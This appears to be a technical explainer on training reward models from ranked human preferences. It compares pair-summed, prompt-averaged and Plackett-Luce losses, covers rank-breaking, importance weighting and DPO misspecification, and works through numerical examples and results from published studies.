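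The concern about imbalance persisted when rankers became neural networks that read text directly. Rahimi, Montazeralghaem and Allan, in *Listwise Neural Ranking Models*, warn that pairwise losses can bias such networks toward queries with more judged or retrieved documents. They took a network designed for pairwise training and retrained it with ListNet's loss, drawing a new random sample of each query's documents before every pass. MAP rose from 0.292 to 0.299 on the Robust04 dataset and from 0.263 to 0.273 on ClueWeb, a collection of web pages. Only the ClueWeb gain was statistically significant, and it disappeared without the random sampling, although several other measures still improved. These scores are averaged over all queries, so we can't tell from them whether queries with few judged documents benefited most.

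### Which findings apply to language models

Pairs are counted the same way for ranked responses, and ties reduce their number just as equal grades do. But the imbalance is usually smaller, because a ranking of nine responses yields at most 36 pairs, while search queries can differ by thousands. InstructGPT's data had four to nine responses per prompt, so before accounting for ties, the largest number of comparisons for a prompt could be at most six times the mean. The worst case in Lan and colleagues' theory, where one query supplies nearly all the pairs, can't occur in such a dataset.

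The effect on the model may not carry over to reward models. Ranking SVM has one weight per feature, and Cao and colleagues used only seven features on OHSUMED. If queries 12 and 50 call for different weights, the model has to compromise, and the query with more pairs has more influence on the result. A reward model with billions of parameters can distinguish prompts by topic and may be able to fit both kinds of prompt. The stability bounds also assume that training exactly minimizes a loss that penalizes large weights, but reward models are often trained for a single pass over the data and stop well short of any minimum.

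Another reason to weight queries equally in search is that search engineers evaluate rankings by query. Developers commonly test a reward model by the share of held-out comparisons it predicts correctly, and if they pool all the comparisons, long rankings dominate the test as well. In the earlier dataset of 1,000 prompts, the 100 with nine responses would supply 40% of such a test. A model trained with a pair-summed loss could then score better than one trained with a prompt-averaged loss, even if it ordered the responses to most prompts less well. Reinforcement learning is closer to search than this pooled test is, because the language model trains on individual prompts. A developer who cares about average performance across prompts can compute accuracy within each held-out prompt before averaging, as search engineers do with queries.

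## When the weighting changes what the model learns

A prompt's weight affects the finished reward model mainly when fitting that prompt better means fitting another worse. Without that trade-off, one prompt can have 36 times the weight of another without changing the model.

### The error that training minimizes

Take one pair of responses to a prompt. Let p be the true probability that an annotator prefers the first response, and q the probability that the reward model gives. Over many comparisons of this pair, the average Bradley-Terry loss splits into two parts:

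average loss = H(p) + D(p, q)

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

H(p) measures how unpredictable the annotators are, and no change to the model can reduce it. D(p, q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the gap between the true probability p and the modeled probability q. It is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend this to a whole dataset. They prove that the loss is a constant plus an average of the gaps, in which each pair counts in proportion to how often the dataset compares it. In a form that also covers other weights:

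loss = constant + sum over all pairs of (weight of the pair) × D(p, q)

Switching from a pair-summed to a prompt-averaged loss changes the weights in this sum but not the gaps. If some setting of the model's parameters makes q equal p for every pair, every gap is zero and the sum is at its minimum for any positive weights. With unlimited data and training that reaches the minimum, both losses then give the same probabilities for every pair in the dataset. If no such setting exists, the model is misspecified, and the minimum is a compromise that fits heavily weighted pairs better than lightly weighted ones.

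Pukdee and colleagues checked part of this on synthetic data with a small neural network. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to about 131,000, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the data followed the Bradley-Terry model. When the data did not, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, although the scores came about as close to their theoretical target as before. The experiment confirms that more data cannot remove misspecification, but the researchers did not vary the weights.

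### A reward model with one feature

Suppose a reward model can detect only whether a response is cautious, for instance whether it includes a warning. It scores cautious responses r and all others zero. Each response is cautious with probability one half. Health questions make up 90% of prompts and have two responses each. When one response in a pair is cautious and the other is not, the cautious one wins 70% of the time. Requests for fiction make up the other 10% of prompts and have nine responses each, and the cautious response wins only 30% of such pairs.

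The model gives both responses in an unmixed pair the same score, so only mixed pairs affect r. The best r makes the modeled probability equal caution's weighted win rate across both topics, so r = ln(win rate / (1 − win rate)).

| | Prompt-averaged | Pair-summed |
|---|---|---|
| Topic B's share of the weight | 10% | 80% |
| Weighted win rate of caution | 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 | 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38 |
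| Learned score r | +0.66 | −0.49 |
| Gap D on topic A | 0.004 | 0.210 |
| Gap D on topic B | 0.269 | 0.014 |

The model therefore learns from the same judgments to reward caution under one loss and to penalize it under the other. Five responses to each topic B prompt, rather than nine, are enough to produce this reversal. Topic B then supplies 53% of the comparisons, and the pair-summed score is negative.

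Reinforcement learning would pass the difference on to the language model. If half its responses were cautious before this training and the drift penalty β were 0.5, an ideally trained model would give cautious responses 79% of the time with the prompt-averaged reward model and 27% of the time with the pair-summed one, on both topics.

If the reward model also receives the topic as an input, it can learn a separate score for caution in each topic. Under either loss, it learns +0.85 for health questions and −0.85 for fiction, so with unlimited data the weights no longer matter. They also matter little if the topics roughly agree. If caution won 60% of mixed pairs in fiction, even the single-feature model would learn a positive score under either loss, +0.80 or +0.49.

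With limited data, weighting prompts equally can make the estimate less precise. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) cites Shimodaira's 2000 result that, if the model is correctly specified, weights can fail to have an effect and the ordinary unweighted estimate is best in large samples. Suppose caution won 70% of mixed pairs in both topics, and the dataset held 1,000 prompts with 4,500 comparisons. If all comparisons were independent, the prompt-averaged estimate would be only as precise as an unweighted one from about 1,100 comparisons. The actual loss is smaller because the 36 comparisons from one ranking are partly redundant.

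### When pair counts reverse a preference

DPO minimizes the same kind of weighted sum, as Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. In their example, one prompt has three responses with true scores of 1, 2 and 0. The language model has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, so no value of θ can make both more likely than response 3.

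| | 10 comparisons of each pair | 50 of responses 1 and 3, 5 of each other pair |
|---|---|---|
| θ after DPO | −0.43 | +0.40 |
| Probability of response 2, the best | 48% | 21% |
| Average true score of the output (1.00 before training) | 1.17 | 0.895 |

In the second dataset, the most frequent comparison is between responses 1 and 3, and response 1 usually wins. The model can fit this comparison only by raising θ, which lowers the probability of the best response and leaves the language model worse than before training. Gopalan and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur even with unlimited and accurate preference data.

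AuxDPO adds to the loss an adjustable correction for each response, so that the language model's parameters do not have to absorb the mismatch. It reached an average true score of 1.20 with both sets of counts. In tests on language models with up to 8 billion parameters, it usually beat DPO, and its lead was clear when training changed only the last layer or a small add-on. This fits the idea that misspecification hurts most when few parameters can change, although the corrections may also help for other reasons.

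### What a larger model can fit

Gopalan and colleagues argue that real language models are also misspecified, because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses. That is true, but a training set contains only a tiny fraction of those prompts and responses. InstructGPT's reward model had at least 5,000 parameters per training comparison, so in this respect large reward models resemble the version of the caution example that takes the topic as an input.

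The Bradley-Terry formula gives each response only one score, so even a large dataset can't make it fit cyclic preferences or, in general, a mixture of annotators with different tastes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports an example with such a mixture in which DPO's preference between two responses switched when a third response's share of the dataset rose from 2% to 4%, although the first two remained equally common. According to the paper, this sensitivity remains even with unlimited data and complete coverage.

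However, these conflicts arise among responses to the same prompt. A network flexible enough to fit every prompt separately would find the best compromise for each one, and multiplying a prompt's entire loss by 36 does not change where that loss is lowest. Pair-summed and prompt-averaged losses would therefore still give the same result. The result would depend on which pairs a developer keeps within each prompt, for example all of them or only those between responses ranked next to each other.

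Near-duplicate responses change the mix of pairs in a similar way. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that standard training with a penalty on large scores fits each response's average win rate against all the responses in the dataset. Adding copies of one response changes what every other response is compared against, which can shift the scores if annotators disagree. Their alternative loss gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others. In a case study with AI-written answers to one prompt and AI annotators, adding near-duplicates changed the scores from the standard loss considerably more than those from the alternative. Dividing by a prompt's number of pairs would not help, because it leaves the proportions within the prompt unchanged.

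### Why weights fade in long training

A network that could fit every comparison still takes time to do so, and researchers have studied how weights affect it during training. Most of this work concerns classification, where importance weighting means multiplying the loss of some examples by a chosen factor.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, using class weights that ranged from 256:1 in favor of one class to 256:1 in favor of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes over the data, no clear relationship remained. The 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image 82% of the time on average, while models that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78%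 of the time. The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases.

The logistic loss explains much of this. If a network already classifies an example correctly by a wide margin m, the loss is close to e^−m. Multiplying it by 36 gives about e^−(m − 3.6), the loss of an example with a margin 3.6 points narrower. That shift is large when margins are one or two points, but it matters less as they grow. Margins keep growing once the network classifies every training example correctly, like the score gaps in the earlier three-option example. For linear networks, theory cited by Byrd and Lipton shows that the boundary between the classes eventually depends only on where the examples lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account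 of how the effect of weighting fades. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same logistic loss, so a reward model that ordered all its training comparisons correctly and kept training should behave similarly.

Anything that stops the margins from growing can preserve the effect of weights. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the effect. Dropout did not restore it; it switches off random parts of the network during training but does not penalize large parameters. The effect of a weight is therefore hard to predict, because it depends on the strength of a penalty that developers usually choose for other reasons.

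Discarding examples can work when reweighting them fails. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) note in *Thumb on the Scale* that reducing the larger class to the size of the smaller one has helped rare classes even in very flexible models. Capping the number of pairs per prompt could therefore have a lasting effect where dividing by n does not.

Stromberg and colleagues themselves studied an intermediate case, in which developers retrain only the last layer of a network on a limited dataset. Some reward models fit this description, including ones that Pukdee and colleagues trained on the frozen outputs of a language model. For two classes, a squared loss and idealized data, the weight on the rare class that equalizes the error rates is

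weight = c/s + (c/s − 1) × δ/(2s − δ)

where s is the rare class's share of the examples, c is the common class's share, and δ is the number of trained parameters divided by the number of examples. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per parameter, the usual ratio of the class sizes gives a weight of 4, but the formula gives 7. If δ exceeds twice the rare class's share, no weight equalizes the errors. By analogy, multiplying by 1/n may correct too little in a reward model with few examples per parameter. But the formula aims at equal error rates, whereas a prompt-averaged loss only equalizes the influence of prompts.

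### Training for about one pass

Reward model training usually stops long before the effect of the weights would fade. *RLBFF* (2025) trained its Bradley-Terry reward models for one pass over the data because such models are known to overfit beyond that. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, also describes one pass as standard practice but found that more can help. It trained eight of its eighteen best models for two passes. That is still far fewer than the 1,000 passes in the cat and dog experiment, although large pretrained networks can fit new data much faster than small networks trained from scratch.

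In this early phase, weights affect what a network learns first. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits apart at step 183. With weights that balanced the classes, it learned all these distinctions by about step 70. In the simplified mathematical model they use to explain this, the final result is the same with or without weights, and the time needed to learn a class is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of examples. If this relationship carried over to preference training, a model would learn preferences about six times as fast on a topic with 36 times as many comparisons.

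Translation models show a similar pattern at a larger scale. In *Upsample or Upweight?* (2024), Li, Xu and colleagues trained models on language pairs with very different amounts of data. When they sampled each dataset in proportion to its size, the model underfitted the smaller languages. Sampling these languages more often at first and proportionally later raised their translation quality by 3.1 points on the standard BLEU scale and lowered that of the larger languages by 0.2.

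Li and colleagues also compared two ways of giving small languages more influence, sampling them more often and multiplying their loss. Both produce the same gradient on average, but the size of the gradients varied more when the loss was multiplied, with a variance of 2.25 against 0.62 for sampling. Models trained with frequent sampling learned faster and overfitted more easily, though both methods reached the same validation loss with enough training. Scattering a prompt's 36 comparisons through the data is closer to frequent sampling, while grouping them into one update with a weight of 36 is closer to multiplying the loss. Two developers who give a prompt the same total weight could therefore get different models after one pass through the data.

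Based on these experiments, the choice between pair-summed and prompt-averaged losses probably affects a reward model trained for one pass, even if the model is large enough to fit every topic. The size of the effect can't be estimated from them, because none involved training on rankings of different lengths. *RewardBench 2* offers some indirect evidence. Reward models trained on one preference dataset were better at safety and at staying on topic, while those trained on another were better at factual accuracy. The source of the comparisons clearly mattered, but the datasets differed in both content and the weight they gave each topic.

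### Tests that repeat the training weights

A test that pools all comparisons repeats the weights of the pair-summed loss, and in the caution example this changes which reward model looks better. Suppose a developer tests the two single-feature models on new prompts with the same mix of topics and numbers of responses. If equal scores count as half right, the results are:

| Test | Prompt-averaged model | Pair-summed model |
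|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all pairs | 44% | 56% |
| Accuracy within each prompt, then averaged | 58% | 42% |

A developer who relied on the pooled test would choose the pair-summed model, although it orders pairs wrongly more often than not on 90% of prompts.

*Cheems* reports both accuracy over all pairs and exact match, which counts each prompt once and measures the share of prompts for which a reward model orders every pair correctly. Each prompt in the benchmark has five responses, and the part built from public prompts averages 6.8 comparisons per prompt after ties are excluded. On these prompts, the paper's own reward model reached 85.7% accuracy but only 50.8% exact match. If its errors had been independent across pairs, exact match would have been about 35%, so the errors seem to cluster in certain prompts, partly because one badly scored response can spoil several pairs. Pooled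 accuracy does not show this clustering. The two measures can also rank models differently: Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B beat CompassJudger-1-14B-Instruct on accuracy, 75.5% to 74.5%, but lost on exact match, 32.0% to 32.7%.

Exact-match scores are hard to compare across rankings of different lengths, because a model that scored responses at random would order two of them correctly half the time but nine of them almost never. *RewardBench 2* uses a more lenient rule, requiring only that the preferred response outscore all the rejected ones. For a dataset with two to nine responses per prompt, accuracy calculated within each prompt and then averaged separately for each topic would be easier to interpret than either measure.

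A real difference between reward models may not show up in the benchmark results of the language models trained with them. *RewardBench 2* used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward models' scores on its benchmark correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the picks. But when it used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models with similar average scores on nine tasks. Such an average could easily miss a change in caution on one topic. Results did fall substantially when the reward model had trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in reinforcement learning, so a developer choosing weights should consider which prompts the language model will later train on.

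## Plackett-Luce loss and pairwise loss compared

A developer can train on the Plackett-Luce probability of each whole ranking instead of choosing weights for pairs. If annotators choose the way the Plackett-Luce model describes, this gets somewhat more information from the same rankings. Prompts still get unequal weight. When all scores are equal, a nine-response prompt counts about 3.2 times as much as a four-response one, compared with six times under the pair-summed loss.

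### Why splitting a full ranking still works

Statisticians call the splitting of rankings into pairs rank-breaking. It can work because every pair in a Plackett-Luce ranking follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) describes the Plackett-Luce model as a race. Each response gets a random finishing time, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean e^(−score), and the ranking is the order of finish. Whether A finishes before B depends only on their two times, not on the other responses. The probability that it does is A's share of their combined strength, where a response's strength is e^(score), and this is the Bradley-Terry probability.

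The true scores match all of these pairwise probabilities at once, so with unlimited full rankings, minimizing either the pair-summed or the prompt-averaged loss recovers those scores.

Comparisons from one ranking are not independent. Suppose A, B and C are equally good. If one annotator compared A with B and another compared A with C, A would win both comparisons one time in four. If one annotator ranked all three, A would come first, and so win both comparisons, one time in three. Within a ranking, the two outcomes therefore have a correlation of one third. A loss that adds up the comparisons does not account for this correlation.

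### The information in one ranking

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine a parameter. When the loss is the negative log-probability of the data, Fisher information equals the curvature of the expected loss at the parameter's true value. With N rankings, the variance of the best estimate is about 1/(N × information per ranking).

Take a reward model with a single feature x, for instance the number of technical terms in a response, and a score of θ × x. Let v be the variance of x among the responses to a prompt. The calculation is simplest when all responses have equal true scores, so that an annotator choosing from m remaining responses picks each with probability 1/m. The information in that choice is the average squared distance of the m feature values from their own mean, which comes to v × (m − 1)/m on average. A full ranking consists of choices from k responses,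 then k − 1, and so on down to 2:

information = v × [(1 − 1/k) + (1 − 1/(k−1)) + … + (1 − 1/2)] = v × (k − H_k)

H_k is the k-th harmonic number, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. The result is 1.92 v for four responses and 6.17 v for nine, so a ranking of nine carries about 3.2 times as much information as a ranking of four. When annotators rank everything they see, Khetan and Oh's lower bound on the error of any unbiased method contains the same quantity, k − H_k.

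A single comparison carries v/2. Adding up k(k−1)/2 of them gives the pair-summed loss a curvature of v × k(k−1)/4, or 3 v for four responses and 18 v for nine. That would be the true information if a different annotator had judged each pair. For pairs from one ranking, it is too high:

- Two comparisons that share a response have outcomes with a correlation of 1/3 and feature differences with a correlation of 1/2, so their pushes on θ have a correlation of 1/6.
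- Each comparison shares a response with 2(k − 2) others.
- The variance of the total push is therefore 1 + 2(k − 2)/6 = (k + 1)/3 times what it would be for independent comparisons.

Dividing the curvature by this factor gives the information that the pair-summed loss actually extracts, v × 3k(k−1)/(4(k+1)).

| Responses | Pair-summed loss, if pairs were independent | Pair-summed loss, actual | Plackett-Luce loss |
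|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 1.80 | 1.92 |
| 7 | 10.50 | 3.94 | 4.41 |
| 9 | 18.00 | 5.40 | 6.17 |

The figures are in units of v. Splitting rankings into pairs preserves 94% of the information in a ranking of four and 88% in a ranking of nine, and the share never falls below 75%, however long the ranking. A developer who splits rankings of nine would need about 14% more of them to reach the same precision. The larger risk is overconfidence, because error margins calculated from the curvature of the pair-summed loss would be too narrow by a factor of 1.8 for rankings of nine.

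### Long rankings under each loss

When all scores are equal, the Plackett-Luce loss has the same gradient with respect to the scores as a pairwise loss that weights each comparison by 2/m, where m is the number of responses still available when the annotator chose the winner. In the sky ranking, the three comparisons that A wins each have a weight of 1/2, the two that B wins each have 2/3, and C over D has 1. These weights total 3.8 for the four responses, compared with 6 under the pair-summed loss. The total is 12.3 rather than 36 for nine responses, and 1 under both losses for two.

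When the Plackett-Luce loss is averaged over prompts, each prompt contributes one term, but the terms differ in size, so the prompts don't count equally. Dividing each term by k − H_k would equalize the prompts when scores are equal, but the balance would shift as the scores spread out.

The weights also vary within a ranking. In a ranking of nine, the comparison between the two worst responses has a weight of 1, while each of the eight comparisons that the best response wins has a weight of 0.22. This weighting is efficient if annotators follow the model all the way down the list. If they rank the top carefully and hurry through the rest, the weighting emphasizes their least reliable judgments.

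The two losses also respond differently to annotator mistakes. If an annotator wrongly ranks a poor response first, the Plackett-Luce loss pushes its score up with a strength of at most 1, compared with up to 8 for the pair-summed loss. If the annotator wrongly ranks a good response last, either loss can push its score down with a strength of nearly 8, but this push is a much larger share of the total under Plackett-Luce.

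The next table compares the losses on two datasets, both of which include 100 prompts with nine responses each. The first, used in the earlier example, also has 900 prompts with four responses each, and the second has 900 with two each. Precision is the information about θ relative to the Plackett-Luce loss, assuming equal scores and a feature that has the same effect on every prompt.

| Loss | Weight of a nine-response prompt relative to a four-response one | Share of the nine-response prompts, first dataset | Precision, first dataset | Precision, second dataset |
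|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | 3.2 | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| Pairwise, each comparison times 3/(k+1) | 3.0 | 25% | 92% | 93% |
| Pair-summed | 6.0 | 40% | 82% | 74% |
| Prompt-averaged | 1.0 | 10% | 82% | 52% |

In the first dataset, the pair-summed and prompt-averaged losses are equally precise, although the pair-summed loss gives long rankings more weight than their information justifies and the prompt-averaged loss gives them less. In the second dataset, the prompt-averaged loss does much worse, because the 100 long rankings contain more than half of the information but receive a tenth of the weight. A developer using a pairwise loss can recover most of the lost precision by weighting each comparison by 3/(k+1), which corrects for the dependence between pairs.

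The calculation assumes that one value of θ is right for every prompt and only has to be estimated from limited data, so it doesn't settle how much a prompt should count. In the earlier caution example, health questions and requests for fiction called for opposite scores. A long ranking measures annotators' taste in fiction more precisely, but that is no reason to let fiction prompts determine how the model answers health questions. Efficient estimation and equal prompt weight are different aims, and a developer with a limited model may have to give up some of one to get the other.

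### Convergence and variance

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* gives the main theoretical comparison of the two losses for language models. It assumes that annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model and that training adjusts only the last layer of the reward model, so scores are linear in fixed features. Under these assumptions, the estimates from both losses converge to the true parameters, and the Plackett-Luce estimate has lower variance in large samples. The double sum in the paper's general formula for the information counts every pair of responses twice. When this sum is halved, the formula reduces to k − H_k at equal scores.

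With limited samples, the full likelihood had a smaller error than split rankings in the paper's simulations, although the proven error bounds seem to favor splitting. The bound for the full likelihood contains a factor of k², which would make it about five times larger for nine responses than for four, while the bound for split rankings does not grow with k in this way. The paper attributes this difference to a loose analysis, and the simulations support that explanation. They used random three-dimensional features and 10 to 500 rankings of either four or nine responses. Both errors shrank as the data grew, and the full likelihood's advantage was larger with nine responses, which is consistent with the equal-score calculation.

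Training on whole rankings does not solve the earlier problem of responses that annotators rarely compare. To address it, the paper proposes lowering a response's score when that score is uncertain, whichever loss the developer uses.

### Choosing which pairs to keep

Developers often keep only some of the pairs, and this can bias the scores even with unlimited data. Suppose annotators rank three responses, of which A has a strength of 4 and B and C have a strength of 1. The true odds of A beating B are 4 to 1. If a developer keeps the same kind of pair from every ranking and trains with the Bradley-Terry loss, the model converges to these odds:

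| Pairs kept from each ranking | Odds of A over B | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 4.0 | 80% |
| Best against one random other | 4.0 | 80% |
| Neighbors only | 2.8 | 74% |
| Best against worst | 10.0 | 91% |

Keeping only pairs of neighbors selects the rankings in which A and B finished close together. B did unusually well in many of those, so the gap between A and B comes out as 1.03 points when it should be 1.39. Keeping only the best and worst has the opposite effect and gives a gap of 2.30. Both methods still put the scores in the right order in this example, but the size of the gaps also affects reinforcement learning because of the drift penalty.

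Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues worked out several of these cases in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, for full rankings that follow Plackett-Luce. They call a selection of pairs consistent if the estimates converge to the true strengths. Consistent selections can consist of all pairs, all pairs that involve the top few positions, all pairs within the bottom few, or all pairs between one position and those below it. Selecting only pairs of neighbors is consistent only if all the strengths are equal.

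Their proofs cover a method that solves equations built from win rates, not the loss that reward models use. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) gives the exact condition for that loss, the pairwise likelihood. If a developer compares the response in a given position with any lower-ranked response, they must compare it with every lower-ranked response and weight those comparisons equally. The weight may differ between positions. Pairing the best response with one other response chosen at random, as in the cleaned UltraFeedback data that RLHFlow lists, satisfies the condition on average.

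Azari Soufiani and colleagues tested their method on synthetic rankings of ten options. With up to 1,000 rankings, using all pairs gave about the same squared error as maximizing the full likelihood, and using only adjacent pairs did worse. On 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, maximizing the full likelihood did better than their method. But that comparison favored the full likelihood, because they had treated its estimate from the whole dataset as the truth.

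### Partial rankings and unequal weights

The condition also explains why weighting all pairs equally can fail when annotators give only part of a ranking. Suppose annotators name the best and worst of four responses, which settles five of the six pairs. If A has a strength of 4 and the other three have a strength of 1, training on these five pairs converges to odds of 4.35 for A against each of the others, instead of 4. The missing comparison is always between the two middle positions. Weaker responses do relatively well against A there, so leaving it out exaggerates A's lead.

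Developers who drop tied pairs from full rankings, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, create similar gaps. Khetan and Oh assume that the missing positions are fixed in advance, so their theory does not quite cover ties, which annotators presumably declare between responses they find equally good.

Khetan and Oh propose a two-part remedy. To get the right answer, the developer keeps only comparisons won by a response whose exact rank is known, and only if it is also known which responses rank below it. In the best-and-worst example, these are the top-ranked response's three wins. The developer has to discard the two middle responses' wins over the worst one, so the method gains nothing from asking annotators for the worst response.

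The second part improves precision by giving each comparison won by the response in position j a weight of 1/(k − j), so that every position except the last contributes a total weight of 1. A full ranking then has a total weight of k − 1, or 3 for four responses and 8 for nine. When all responses have equal scores, these weights preserve about 97% of the Plackett-Luce information for both lengths. In simulations where annotators ranked their favorites from sets of 128 items, this weighted pairwise loss was as accurate as the full likelihood and more accurate than the equally weighted loss. Most of the disadvantage of splitting rankings into pairs therefore comes from weighting the pairs equally.

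One of their simulations comes close to directly testing what happens when long and short rankings share a dataset. In it, 1,024 annotators ranked their top 8 out of 128 items, while 81,920 others picked the better of two. These two-item choices made up only 7.5% of all pairs but ten of every eleven positions that annotators filled. When all pairs had equal weight, the two-item choices hardly affected the result, so the mean squared error was roughly ten times as high as with the proposed weights. The same mechanism operates in preference datasets for language models, but these are much less lopsided, so the precision losses in the earlier table are smaller.

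These results are consistent with the finding that split rankings converge, because that finding covers full rankings with every pair included at equal weight, which satisfies Zhao and Xia's condition. The bias arises when annotators leave part of the order open or developers select pairs by position. Khetan and Oh's gain from unequal weights on complete top rankings would be expected if equal weights give unbiased estimates with higher variance.

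### If annotators do not follow Plackett-Luce

Plackett-Luce is a random utility model. In such models, an annotator's impression of each response is its score plus random noise, and the annotator ranks the responses by these impressions. Plackett-Luce results when the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed. Another natural assumption is symmetric Gaussian noise.

Zhao and Xia prove that under Gaussian noise, and other symmetric noise that meets a technical condition, using all pairs with equal weight is the only consistent choice. Khetan and Oh's weights would then bias the scores, and so would pairing the best response with a random other. This is a good argument for simple splitting, because nobody knows the shape of annotators' noise and only equal weights work both here and under the Plackett-Luce model. The prompt-averaged loss shares this advantage, since dividing a prompt's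 loss by its number of pairs keeps the weights within its ranking equal. The proof requires the developer to replace the logistic function with the one that matches the noise. The usual logistic loss would still fit Gaussian rankings imperfectly, although the logistic and Gaussian curves have similar shapes.

Efficiency also trades off against computing time. In experiments with rankings of ten options, Zhao and Xia gave extra weight to pairs with similar scores. On large datasets, this was more accurate than Khetan and Oh's weights but slower, and an algorithm aimed at the full likelihood was more accurate and slower still. For reward models, the difference in speed hardly matters because running the network on each response takes far longer than computing either loss from the scores.

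### Do longer rankings help?

Earlier guarantees for learning from rankings did not improve with the number of responses, and some got worse, which made little sense given that a longer ranking contains more information. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, proved a better one. Their algorithm chooses which responses to show for each prompt, favoring sets about which the model is most uncertain, and learns from an annotator's ranking. After T rankings of k responses each, it picks a response for each prompt. The average amount by which these picks fall short of the best available response is, up to logarithmic factors and terms that fade faster, at most proportional to

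d / √(T × k)

where d is the number of features. Doubling the length of the rankings thus improves the guarantee as much as doubling their number. This fits the equal-score calculation, in which the information grows roughly in proportion to k. The researchers also prove that no method can do better than d/(k√T), which leaves open whether longer rankings could help even more. That seems unlikely, because a ranking consists of only k − 1 choices and each can carry only a limited amount of information.

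The guarantee has the same leading term for the Plackett-Luce loss and for split rankings. A secondary term, which matters most when there are few rankings, grows with k⁴ for Plackett-Luce but not for splitting. Lee and colleagues think this may explain why splitting works well in practice, though the extra factor could also come from a loose proof, as in the earlier paper.

In their experiment with synthetic data, the algorithm could choose up to five of 100 responses in each of 200 rounds, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs. The final shortfall was about 0.04 with the Plackett-Luce loss and 0.02 with split rankings:

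| Way of choosing responses | Plackett-Luce loss | Split rankings |
|---|---|---|
| DopeWolfe, an earlier method designed for a single prompt | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Current favorite against one random response | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Random sets of five | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| The new algorithm | 0.04 | 0.02 |

With only two responses, as in the second row, the two losses are identical, yet the results differ by 0.01. A difference of that size can therefore come from random variation or implementation details, so the 0.01 lead of splitting with random sets of five is little evidence that splitting is better. The 0.02 lead with the new algorithm is larger, but Lee and colleagues attribute it to an approximation. To choose responses under Plackett-Luce, the algorithm has to average over possible rankings, and they estimated this average from only five simulated rankings. Under splitting, they could calculate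 the corresponding quantity exactly. The software also updates the parameters once for every pair under splitting, which means ten updates for five responses, compared with at most five under Plackett-Luce.

The same averaging made the Plackett-Luce version slower, taking 6.9 seconds rather than 1.3 for 200 rounds with ten responses. A developer who trains on rankings that annotators have already made doesn't have to choose responses, so would avoid the approximation and most of the delay.

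Lee and colleagues then used real prompts and responses, with an existing reward model in place of the annotator. Results improved as the maximum set size rose from two to seven, but the researchers ran the new algorithm only with split rankings, so these tests don't show which loss is better. On Nectar, a dataset with seven responses per prompt, the algorithm often chose fewer than seven, with an average of 4.8. When a prompt has few responses, the last ones may not be informative enough to be worth adding.

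### Preferences close to certainty

When annotators nearly always agree, tiny changes in win rates can greatly change both models' predictions. Suppose A and C each beat B 99% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then gives A a 50% chance of beating C. If A's win rate against B rises to 99.9%, its predicted chance of beating C rises to 91%. Reliably distinguishing a 99% win rate from a 99.9% one would take several hundred judgments.

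According to Katkuri and colleagues, Xu and Kankanhalli proved that Plackett-Luce is strictly more robust to this sensitivity than Bradley-Terry. The example above would come out the same under Plackett-Luce, which gives every pair the same odds as Bradley-Terry does. The advantage presumably concerns choices among three or more responses, so it may not help much if a developer cares mainly about pairwise predictions. Near-certain preferences are common, for instance when one response is a refusal or nonsense. A penalty on extreme scores would limit the damage under either loss.

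### Theory against experiment

Plackett-Luce has a modest theoretical advantage that depends on annotators following the model, and real rankings often don't fit it. Khetan and Oh combined the 5,000 sushi rankings in several ways and measured how well each combined ranking agreed with the individual ones, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The full likelihood and their weighted pairwise loss both scored 0.309. The Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others, uses no probability model and scored 0.315.

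Katkuri and colleagues tested the losses on neural reward models in their robot-arm experiments. They trained one reward model on the AI judge's whole rankings and another on the pairs that such rankings imply, using the same number of queries. The best Plackett-Luce configuration reached a mean success rate of 86%. In each of three tasks, Plackett-Luce matched or beat the other methods with at least one ranking length, although having three lengths to choose from made this easier. In two of the tasks, the best method that learned from preferences was either Plackett-Luce or split rankings, so the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer either.

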